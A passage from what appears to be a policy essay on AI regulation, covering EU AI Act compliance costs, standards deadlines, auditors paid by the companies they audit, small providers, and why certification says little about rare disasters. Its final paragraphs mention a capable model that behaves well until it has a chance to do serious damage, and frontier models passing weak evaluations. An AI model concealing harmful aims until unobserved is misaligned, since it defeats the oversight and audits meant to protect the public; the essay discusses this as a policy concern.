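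AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, along with 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company estimated more than €200,000 for certification, and legal technology companies reported €200,000–300,000 a year. Most of the organisations said that a company needs about 12 months to comply with a single standard, even with outside help. A manufacturing company could document how it had developed its system but did not know which performance tests an authority would accept.

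These are mostly forecasts from companies that would like lighter rules. Kilian heads a company that tests AI systems, Ebel works there too, and Jäck works for an institute linked to an investment firm, so they are not neutral either. The 12-month estimate is still useful for judging the new timetable. A provider that began work when the Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026 has more than 13 months before the duties for recruitment software start in December 2027. If the Commission cites the risk management standard in spring 2027, the provider will have only about seven months to work on it, while also working on EN 18286.

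### Box-ticking and paid auditors

Critics say that audits produce paperwork instead of safety, and a bias audit of random numbers is an example. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms often adopt management standards to look legitimate and change little in their daily work. Defenders can point to the American injury figures, since OHSAS 18001 also consisted of procedures. Results probably depend on whether a company has its own reasons to use what it learns. Auditors in New York could report a ratio of 0.6 without anyone having to act on it. An empty audit would be much less attractive if the law required the employer to fix the tool, stop using it or justify the gap, and if someone checked that the employer had done so.

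The second complaint is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Wright and colleagues cite studies of air pollution which found that both regulated firms and outside auditors had supplied false data. Gerchick and colleagues describe a firm that gives hiring tools a "pass" on various criteria, and they found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool. This does not prove that the firm is lenient, because clients who fail may not publish their audits, but a reader of its reports cannot rule out leniency.

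Auditors reply that their reputation is their main asset and that nobody but the provider would pay them. Reputation is a weak safeguard as long as outsiders cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one. Finding someone to pay is a real difficulty, but providers can pay for audits without choosing their own auditors. An authority could collect fees from all providers, assign auditors at random and have a second auditor repeat some of the work. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing the provider and would risk being caught for doing so.

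### Small companies

Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A cost of €100,000 a year works out at €5,000 per employee for a start-up of 20 people and €25 for a company of 4,000, although the larger company will usually have more systems to cover. Several organisations that Kilian and colleagues interviewed also complained that large corporations dominate the writing of the standards. If small providers leave the market, employers will have fewer rankers to choose from, and a fault in one of the remaining products will affect more applicants.

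The argument against exempting small companies is that a rejected applicant suffers the same loss whether the provider has 20 employees or 4,000. An exemption would also let a five-person start-up sell an untested system for ranking applicants to the largest employers in Europe. Kilian and colleagues recommend financial support and detailed technical guidance, which would lower the cost of compliance without reducing protection. Established healthcare and legal technology companies in the interviews thought that regulation could increase trust in their market, and those used to the rules for medical devices were more confident about the deadlines.

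### Rare disasters and the most capable models

The evidence from workplaces concerns harms that happen often. If two equally large groups of firms have 1,000 and 800 injuries in a year, researchers can be confident that the gap is real, because chance alone would typically produce a difference of only about 42. AI disasters might be much rarer. If one group of AI developers would cause a disaster once in 50 years on average, certification that lowered the rate by the same 20% would reduce it to once in about 62 years. After 20 years, the most likely record for either group would be no disasters. That record wouldn't show whether certification had worked, and if the potential disaster were large enough, waiting for better data would be unacceptable anyway.

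Auditors of the most capable models may also know less about them than the developers do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent evaluators, but a model may still pass only because the test was weak. A certificate could then do harm if it led a government or a board of directors to allow a release that they would otherwise have delayed.

Defenders of audits can make their case without claiming that a checklist can prove a model safe. Severe accidents can start with ordinary failures, such as the unsealed test environment behind Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, and a competent auditor can find an open internet connection without understanding how the model reasons. Near misses are also more frequent than disasters. If developers reported them in the same way, researchers could compare the rates before and after a new requirement, much as Viswanathan and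 colleagues did with injuries. Researchers would learn most about accidents caused by carelessness and much less about a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage, because such a model might cause no near misses.
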